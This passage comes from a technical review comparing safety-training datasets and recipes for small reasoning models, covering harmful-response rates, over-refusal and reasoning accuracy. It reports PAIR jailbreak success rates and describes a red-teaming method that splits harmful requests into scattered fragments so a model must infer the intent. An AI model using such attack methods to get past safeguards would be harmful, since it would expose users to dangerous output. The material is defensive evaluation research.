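where *T* is the number of tokens in the response. A perplexity of 1 means that the model predicted every token with certainty. Lee and colleagues' data had a perplexity of 1.55 for Qwen3-1.7B, compared with 7.35 for STAR-1. In other words, the student gave each token a typical probability of about 65% in its own data and 14% in STAR-1.

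Perplexity reflects how varied the text is as well as its mismatch with the student, so a dataset of near-identical refusals could score low whoever wrote them. Lee and colleagues also sampled their responses at a temperature of 0.6, which favours the student's most probable tokens and lowers the perplexity further.

The likelihood of the training responses under the student model is also a poor predictor of the damage in this case. STAR-1's responses were far less likely under Qwen3-1.7B than the model's own, yet training on them did no measurable harm to its reasoning. Its average reasoning accuracy was 64.9% before safety training, 65.0% after STAR-1 and 64.4% after training on its own responses.

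Zhang and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. They trained R1-7B on traces from R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using several instructions. These teachers presumably differ a lot in style, but the students' reasoning averages were all between 57.4% and 60.3%, compared with 58.4% for the original R1-7B.

Both cases use about 1,000 safety examples. Training on so little unfamiliar text may not change the student model enough to affect its reasoning, especially at a low learning rate.

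### Swapping data between two small models

The strongest evidence that familiarity matters comes from an experiment with much more safety training. Lee and colleagues had Qwen3-1.7B and the 1.5-billion-parameter R1 student respond to SafeChain's prompts, with the same instruction to refuse harmful ones. They then trained each model on the other's responses.

Qwen3-1.7B lost 22.6 points of average reasoning accuracy when it trained on the R1 student's responses, compared with half a point when it trained on its own. The larger loss left it at about 42%, well below the R1 student's 53.8%. This suggests that the unfamiliar data disrupted skills the model already had, because merely copying a weaker reasoner should have left it near that reasoner's level.

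This is an experiment, not just a correlation, but it changes more than familiarity. The R1 student's responses were probably worse as well as different, and Lee and colleagues' filter checked only for safety. The two families also format their traces differently, as the R1 students leave out the opening marker. If the training data taught Qwen3-1.7B to leave it out too, some of the loss could come from an easily fixed formatting problem.

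Familiar data improved safety less for the R1 students. The R1 student's safety average rose by 14.3 points with Qwen3-1.7B's responses, but by only 8.0 with its own. R1-7B's safety rose by 25.3 points with Qwen3-8B's responses, compared with 14.3 with its own. Reasoning got worse whenever models trained on each other's responses, so the choice of whose responses to use involved a trade-off between safety and reasoning, at least for the R1 students.

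A larger teacher from the same family didn't reliably help. Lee and colleagues report that the 1.5-billion-parameter R1 student gained more reasoning per point of safety when trained on its own responses than on those of the 8-billion-parameter R1 student.

They also tried directly keeping the student close to its original behaviour. In one version of the training for Qwen3-0.6B, they replaced the usual loss on harmless prompts with a penalty for departing from the original model's token probabilities. Average reasoning accuracy rose from 44.0% to 45.5%, and the safety average improved from 29.7% to 26.4% (lower is better). The reasoning gain is small enough to be noise, though it is in the direction the theory predicts. The whole process took 3.45 hours instead of 3.05.

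None of these experiments filters a single pool by perplexity, so they don't show a builder whether that filter works. A direct test would sample several responses to each prompt from one teacher, discard the unsafe ones, and train one student on the lowest-perplexity response to each prompt, another on the highest, and a third on a random one. Scoring would take fairly little compute, because the student only has to process each response. The test would also have to measure safety, since a filter for low perplexity could select the traces that teach the student least.

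### Self-taught traces against stronger teachers

*STAR-S* gives a different reason to use a student's own traces: they can be made as good for safety as those of much stronger models. The model first reasons about prompts with written safety rules in its context. Many of its traces begin with flawed reasoning from an earlier response, given without the rules, and the model has to correct it. If it still fails to refuse a harmful request, it gets a hint that the request is harmful and tries again. The original model is fine-tuned on the results that pass a safety filter, and the improved version generates the data for the next round.

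The study compared two rounds of this training with training on traces from three large models given the same rules. The table shows the average percentage of safe responses across six jailbreak tests. The "own traces, one round" row is a simpler baseline, in which the student learns from its own rule-guided responses without the flawed openings or hints.

| Source of traces | R1-14B | Qwen3-14B |
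|---|---|---|
| Own traces, one round | 81.1 | 87.4 |
| GLM-4.5 | 88.7 | 87.2 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 87.4 | 89.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 92.9 | 91.5 |
| *STAR-S* | 93.6 | 95.8 |

The paper also prints 94.15 as the *STAR-S* average for Qwen3-14B, but the six scores behind it average 95.8.

*STAR-S* outperformed all three teachers, though by less than a point in the closest case. Its advantage seems to come from the flawed openings, hints and repeated rounds rather than from the traces being familiar to the students. Without those extra steps, the students' own traces did 6 to 12 points worse than the teachers' for R1-14B and roughly matched the weakest teacher's for Qwen3-14B. Removing the openings or the hints also lowered safety in the study's ablations.

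*STAR-S* also preserved general ability. Average accuracy across two mathematics tests and two tests of knowledge and science went from 91.0% to 90.6% for R1-14B and stayed at 92.2% for Qwen3-14B. These tests are fairly easy for such models, so the results don't show how the method would affect AIME or LiveCodeBench, where trace-free training caused some of its largest drops. The comparison with the three teachers measured jailbreak safety, so it doesn't show whether self-taught traces preserve reasoning better than distilled ones.

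## What happens when other teams retrain on the same datasets

Most of the results so far come from teams that tested their own datasets with their own training recipes. Lee and colleagues independently tested two of those datasets, SafeChain and STAR-1, as baselines for THINKSAFE. They trained seven student models on the full datasets with LoRA. Only some of the published differences remained.

### SafeChain and STAR-1 on seven students

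The table covers four of the seven students, and all figures are percentages. "Three tests" is the average harmful-response rate on HarmBench, StrongREJECT and WildJailbreak. The safety average adds over-refusal as a fourth, equally weighted part. Lower is better in every column except the last, where higher is better.

| Student | Training data | StrongREJECT, harmful | Three tests, harmful | Over-refusal | Safety average | Reasoning |
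|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | none | 4.5 | 26.0 | 0.4 | 19.6 | 76.1 |
| | SafeChain | 39.0 | 38.9 | 1.2 | 29.4 | 78.7 |
| | STAR-1 | 1.3 | 18.3 | 6.8 | 15.4 | 78.6 |
| R1-8B | none | 54.0 | 52.0 | 0.4 | 39.1 | 67.7 |
| | SafeChain | 46.3 | 44.4 | 1.6 | 33.7 | 64.1 |
| | STAR-1 | 3.5 | 14.1 | 12.0 | 13.6 | 64.5 |
| R1-7B | none | 63.6 | 57.9 | 1.2 | 43.7 | 69.2 |
| | SafeChain | 54.6 | 50.5 | 0.4 | 38.0 | 69.3 |
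| | STAR-1 | 47.9 | 49.9 | 2.4 | 38.0 | 68.2 |
| R1-1.5B | none | 82.1 | 67.0 | 0.0 | 50.2 | 53.8 |
| | SafeChain | 76.7 | 61.0 | 0.4 | 45.8 | 53.5 |
| | STAR-1 | 77.0 | 63.1 | 1.2 | 47.7 | 52.2 |

Training on STAR-1 gave a higher safety average than training on SafeChain for R1-8B and all four Qwen3 students, by 3 to 20 points. The two datasets tied on R1-7B, and SafeChain was ahead on R1-1.5B by a margin small enough to be chance.

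Wang and colleagues compared STAR-1 with SafeChain on only two student models, R1-1.5B and R1-7B. STAR-1 led the full SafeChain dataset by 19.0 and 22.7 points, respectively, in average safety rate. That lead did not replicate on those two models, but a similar one appeared on five others.

The safety average can also hide a trade-off. For Qwen3-0.6B, the averages were fairly close, at 41.9% for STAR-1 and 45.3% for SafeChain. The student trained on STAR-1 gave fewer harmful responses on the three tests (48.4% against 60.4%) but refused 22.4% of harmless requests, while the one trained on SafeChain refused none.

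Neither dataset was consistently better for reasoning. The apparent gain for Qwen3-8B is doubtful. Its GPQA score rose from 50.7% to between 57% and 62% after training with each of the six datasets or methods Lee and colleagues tried, including DirectRefusal, which contains no scientific reasoning. The test probably understated the original model's ability, perhaps because of how the model formatted its answers.

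### Why SafeChain made some students less safe

Training on SafeChain raised Qwen3-8B's harmful-response rate on StrongREJECT from 4.5% to 39.0%. Lee and colleagues also trained 14- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 models on SafeChain, and the rate rose for all six sizes of Qwen3. For the 14-billion-parameter model, it rose from 3.2% to 46.7%. The rate fell for all three models distilled from R1.

The results on HarmBench suggest a reason. Of the nine students trained on SafeChain, the five that began with harmful-response rates above 50% all improved, and the four that began below 40% all got worse. The nine started between 30% and 68% and finished between 41% and 59%. SafeChain seems to pull students towards a middling level of safety, whether they start above or below it.

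That level may come from the teacher, R1-70B. When Jiang and colleagues sampled R1-70B's responses to 60 StrongREJECT prompts, about 40% were unsafe. On the full test, the four larger Qwen3 students had unsafe rates of 39% to 47%. Copying unsafe answers can't fully explain these rates, since SafeChain's filter probably left only a small share of such answers in the training set. The students may instead have learned R1-70B's general approach to requests, which is to work out how to help. Lee and colleagues didn't examine the traces for this, so it is only a guess.

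But another of their experiments does point to the teacher. Qwen3-8B had a safety average of 21.3% after training on its own uninstructed responses, compared with 29.4% after training on SafeChain (lower is safer). Both training sets used SafeChain's prompts and the five-of-five rule, and the main difference was which model wrote the responses. The prompts can't be the whole problem, because THINKSAFE used them too and brought the same student down to 4.5%.

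Lee and colleagues describe SafeChain's teacher as the full DeepSeek-R1, which they list at 685 billion parameters, but Jiang and colleagues, who made the dataset, name R1-70B. The discrepancy matters because STAR-1's teacher was the full R1, which is much safer than R1-70B on StrongREJECT. A reader who relied on Lee and colleagues' description would think the two datasets shared a teacher, and might credit STAR-1's policies or judge with an advantage that came partly from its teacher.

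### One student, three training recipes

Three teams have trained R1-7B on all of SafeChain and tested it on StrongREJECT, with Llama-Guard as the grader. Two of them also trained it on STAR-1. The table gives the percentage of safe responses.

| Team | Before training | SafeChain | STAR-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | 36.4 | 53.4 | not tested |
| Wang and colleagues | 36.1 | 64.9 | 99.0 |
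| Lee and colleagues | 36.4 | 45.4 | 52.1 |

Different teams' scores are almost identical before fine-tuning, but they differ by up to 19.5 points, or five standard errors, after fine-tuning on SafeChain and by 47 points after fine-tuning on STAR-1.

Sampling settings probably don't explain most of this disagreement. Wang and colleagues used greedy decoding and Lee and colleagues sampled one response per prompt, yet both measured the untrained R1-7B at about 36% and got similar results for the untrained R1-1.5B (18.2% and 17.9%). Their results for the untrained R1-8B differ by 13 points, so the settings do matter for some models, but their STAR-1 results are closest on that model.

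The training recipes differed much more. Wang and colleagues updated all of the student's weights. With LoRA, each original weight matrix *W* stays fixed, and training adjusts two thin matrices, *A* and *B*, whose product is added to it:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA.$$

The rank *r* limits how complicated the change can be, and α scales its size. Lee and colleagues set *r* to 32 and α to 16, and applied LoRA to only two of the matrices in each attention layer. This trains about 10 million parameters in R1-7B, compared with 7.6 billion in full fine-tuning.

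Lee and colleagues trained with LoRA at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, the same rate Wang and colleagues used. LoRA usually needs a higher rate than full fine-tuning, so the student may have learned too little. In their study of hesitant traces, Zhang and colleagues found that lowering R1-7B's learning rate from 5 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁶ preserved reasoning slightly better but left the student much easier to attack. The R1-7B that Lee and colleagues trained on STAR-1 is similar: it kept nearly all its reasoning ability and rarely over-refused, but its safety improved only modestly.

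A shortage of training steps is a less convincing explanation. Lee and colleagues report a batch size of 8 for all their experiments, compared with 128 in the original STAR-1 recipe, so five passes over 1,000 examples would take 625 weight updates instead of about 40. SafeChain's 40,000 examples would take 15,000 updates over three passes, yet R1-1.5B still gave harmful responses to 76.7% of StrongREJECT prompts after training. In tests by Wang and colleagues, the same model trained on the same data gave harmful responses to 35.1% of the prompts.

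LoRA can't be the full explanation, however, because it worked well on R1-8B. The model responded safely to 96.5% of StrongREJECT prompts after LoRA training on STAR-1, compared with 100% after full fine-tuning. One untested possibility is that its general Llama base contained more knowledge about harmful requests than the mathematics models behind R1-1.5B and R1-7B, so a small adjustment was enough to make the model use it.

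A comparison can't show which dataset is better if the training recipe doesn't change the student model much. R1-1.5B started with a harmful-response rate of 82.1% on StrongREJECT, and all six methods that Lee and colleagues tried, including their own, left it between 73% and 83%.

Lee and colleagues ran two comparisons that bear on the recipe. The first tested SafeKey, which trains on STAR-1's 1,000 examples but adds a component meant to strengthen safety signals in the student's hidden states. Compared with ordinary training on STAR-1, SafeKey improved the safety average for R1-7B (33.0% against 38.0%, where lower is safer) but worsened it for R1-8B (20.9% against 13.6%). Both methods used the same examples, so neither difference came from the filter.

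The other case involves SafePath, which trains a student to begin its reasoning with a sentence about thinking of safety first. SafePath normally uses 400 examples. When Lee and colleagues applied it to the full set of SafeChain prompts, Qwen3-8B's safety average improved from 20.7% to 11.5%. A method that looks weak at its published dataset size can therefore look much stronger with more data, although this experiment also increased the amount of training.

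They leave a comparison of LoRA with full fine-tuning to future work. Training R1-7B on STAR-1 with each method at a few learning rates would probably show why the results differ, and each run needs only 1,000 examples.

### STAR-1's over-refusal: 2.4% or 36.4%

Lee and colleagues report that R1-7B refused only 2.4% of XSTest's safe prompts after training on STAR-1. Two other studies found rates about 15 times as high. The last column below gives the share of plain harmful requests that got an unsafe response.

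| Study | Over-refusal before | Over-refusal after STAR-1 | Unsafe responses after STAR-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | 1.2% | 2.4% | 47.9% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 0.8% | 34.0% | 0.0% |
| *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* | 1.6% | 36.4% | 0.0% |

The graders probably don't explain the gap. In all three studies, the original R1-7B refuses almost nothing. Lee and colleagues detected refusals with WildGuard, which found many in other versions of the same student, including a 43.6% refusal rate after training on DirectRefusal.

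The last column shows that the student that rarely refused harmless requests also gave unsafe responses to nearly half of the harmful ones. A simpler explanation is that weak training probably caused both the low over-refusal and the poor safety. The 2.4% is therefore not evidence that STAR-1 avoids over-refusal. The higher figures are also consistent with the over-refusal that Wang and colleagues found in their own students.

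The results for SafePath differ in the same way. R1-7B refused none of the safe prompts when Lee and colleagues trained it with SafePath, but it refused 41.2% in the long-context study.

That study also tested whether the model could work out a harmful purpose from scattered pieces of a request, which none of the dataset papers measured. It split each of 100 harmful requests from AdvBench into fragments, none of which gave the whole request, and then used a neutral question to ask the model to put the information together. As a control, the study also placed the complete request in the text.

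The study used a Gemini model to grade the responses and applied a lenient standard, counting a response as unsafe only if it fully carried out the harmful request. The original R1-7B scored 72.0% safe on the complete requests, twice its safe rate on StrongREJECT in the other papers.

The STAR-1 student was safe on all of the explicit requests, but on only 55.0% of the requests where it had to infer the harm. The original model was safe on 34.2% of that second group, so training removed less than a third of its failures there. The SafePath student was safe on 82.3% of the same group, with slightly more over-refusal.

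Stricter filtering is unlikely to close this gap. STAR-1's examples are single requests, and GPT-4o judged how well R1 handled each one. Filtering can't select examples of recognising harmful intent scattered through a long document if the pool contains none, so a team that wants to train for this would have to generate them first.

### Tests of the released models

A team can also download the finished models and test them side by side. This avoids the risk of training poorly on another team's dataset, but the models may then differ in training recipe as well as data.

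Zhang and colleagues compared their 8-billion-parameter RealSafe-R1 model with SafeChain's. On StrongREJECT's 0-to-1 scale, where lower is better, the original R1-8B scored 0.36, the SafeChain model 0.19 and the RealSafe-R1 model 0.00. Under the PAIR jailbreak, the scores were 0.71, 0.68 and 0.25. SafeChain's training roughly halved compliance with plain harmful requests but gave almost no protection against PAIR.

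This makes it less likely that LoRA alone explains SafeChain's modest results for R1-8B in the tests by Lee and colleagues. The SafeChain model scored higher than RealSafe-R1 on GPQA and LiveCodeBench and lower on MATH-500, each time by less than 2.5 points.

Zhang and colleagues, a separate team, compared the released STAR-1 and RealSafe-R1 models with their own student models, which they had trained on 1,000 examples from R1 with the improved instruction. The table gives percentages for the 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions.

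| Model | PAIR success, 7B | PAIR success, 32B | Over-refusal, 7B | Over-refusal, 32B | Reasoning, 7B | Reasoning, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAR-1 | 42 | 46 | 34.0 | 12.4 | 58.9 | 70.6 |
| RealSafe-R1 | 8 | 12 | 36.0 | 16.0 | 58.3 | 72.3 |
| Improved instruction | 12 | 8 | 6.7 | 7.3 | 58.9 | 73.4 |

On plain requests, five of the six models gave no unsafe responses, and the sixth gave two out of 50. But the PAIR attack's success rate was 34 percentage points higher against STAR-1 than against RealSafe-R1 at both sizes, a gap of about four standard errors each time. Readers would not have predicted this gap from STAR-1's excellent StrongREJECT scores.

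At 32 billion parameters, RealSafe-R1's lead over STAR-1, which filtered its data with a judge, doesn't depend on RealSafe-R1's check for an explicit refusal or on its having 15 times as many examples. Zhang and colleagues trained a student of that size on only 1,000 responses to the RealSafe instruction, with a safety classifier in place of the refusal check, and PAIR's success rate against it was almost as low as against RealSafe-R1 (14%). PAIR succeeded more often against the 7-billion-parameter version (32%).

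The improved instruction's strong results call for some caution. Its designers ran the comparison and chose their learning rate using the same kinds of test, and only their training data included harmless prompts from XSTest.

### Dataset rankings and the value of filters

A ranking of whole datasets can disprove a broad claim about a filter, because one clear counterexample is enough. SafeChain's results on Qwen3 show that training only on responses a safety classifier has passed can still make a student model much less safe.

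A ranking can't establish how much the filter contributed to a good result, though, because the datasets differ in much more than their filters. The training recipe can also matter more than the filter. On StrongREJECT, R1-7B's safety rate differed by 47 points between two teams that trained it on the same STAR-1 examples. With the recipe held fixed, training on top-scoring rather than middling examples made a difference of 5.7 points on that test.

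Even the result of that controlled comparison may depend on the training recipe. Wang and colleagues ran it only with full fine-tuning on R1-1.5B and R1-7B. Both models improved much less than R1-8B when Lee and colleagues trained them on STAR-1 with LoRA. R1-1.5B's harmful rate on StrongREJECT was 82.1% before any training and 77.0% after training on the top-scoring examples, so middling examples had little room to do worse. A builder who plans to use LoRA therefore can't assume that paying for a judge will bring the published benefit.

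A team could test this by training R1-7B and R1-8B on STAR-1 and, separately, on a random 1,000 examples from the same pool, once with LoRA and once with full fine-tuning. That would take eight training runs, or 24 with three random seeds for each.
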